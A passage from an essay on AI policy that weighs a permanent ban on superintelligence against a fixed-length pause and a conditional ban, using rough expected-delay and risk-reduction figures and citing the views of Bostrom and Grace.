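As a rough illustration, suppose campaigners have either a 5 percent chance of winning a permanent ban or a 20 percent chance of winning a pause that lasts exactly 20 years. If the ban has a 1 percent chance of ending each year, it lasts 100 years on average. Campaigning for the ban then gives a slightly longer expected delay, at 5 years against 4. But if the risk starts at 30 percent and falls by 5 percent a year during a delay, campaigning for the pause reduces it by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and campaigning for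 the ban by only about 1.3. The pause does better because most of the fall in risk comes in the early years of a delay. If safety improved very slowly, or not at all, the permanent ban would do better because its expected delay is longer.

Campaigners could also ask for a prohibition that ends only when the world meets a condition. *AI 2040* partly works this way, since it lets the pause continue indefinitely if nobody learns how to make superintelligence safe. Bostrom compares the leaders in charge of such a pause to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, because they might decide "not today" each time the launch date came around. He thinks competition would usually prevent endless postponement, but worries more about a world in which one international body decides. Grace found the fear that a halt would never end so strange that she thought she must be missing some of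 the reasoning.

A conditional ban could therefore last as long as a permanent one, and it would probably be easier to agree on. The condition is its weak point, because a government that wanted to build superintelligence could claim that its scientists had shown it to be safe, and other governments would need a way to decide whether that was true.
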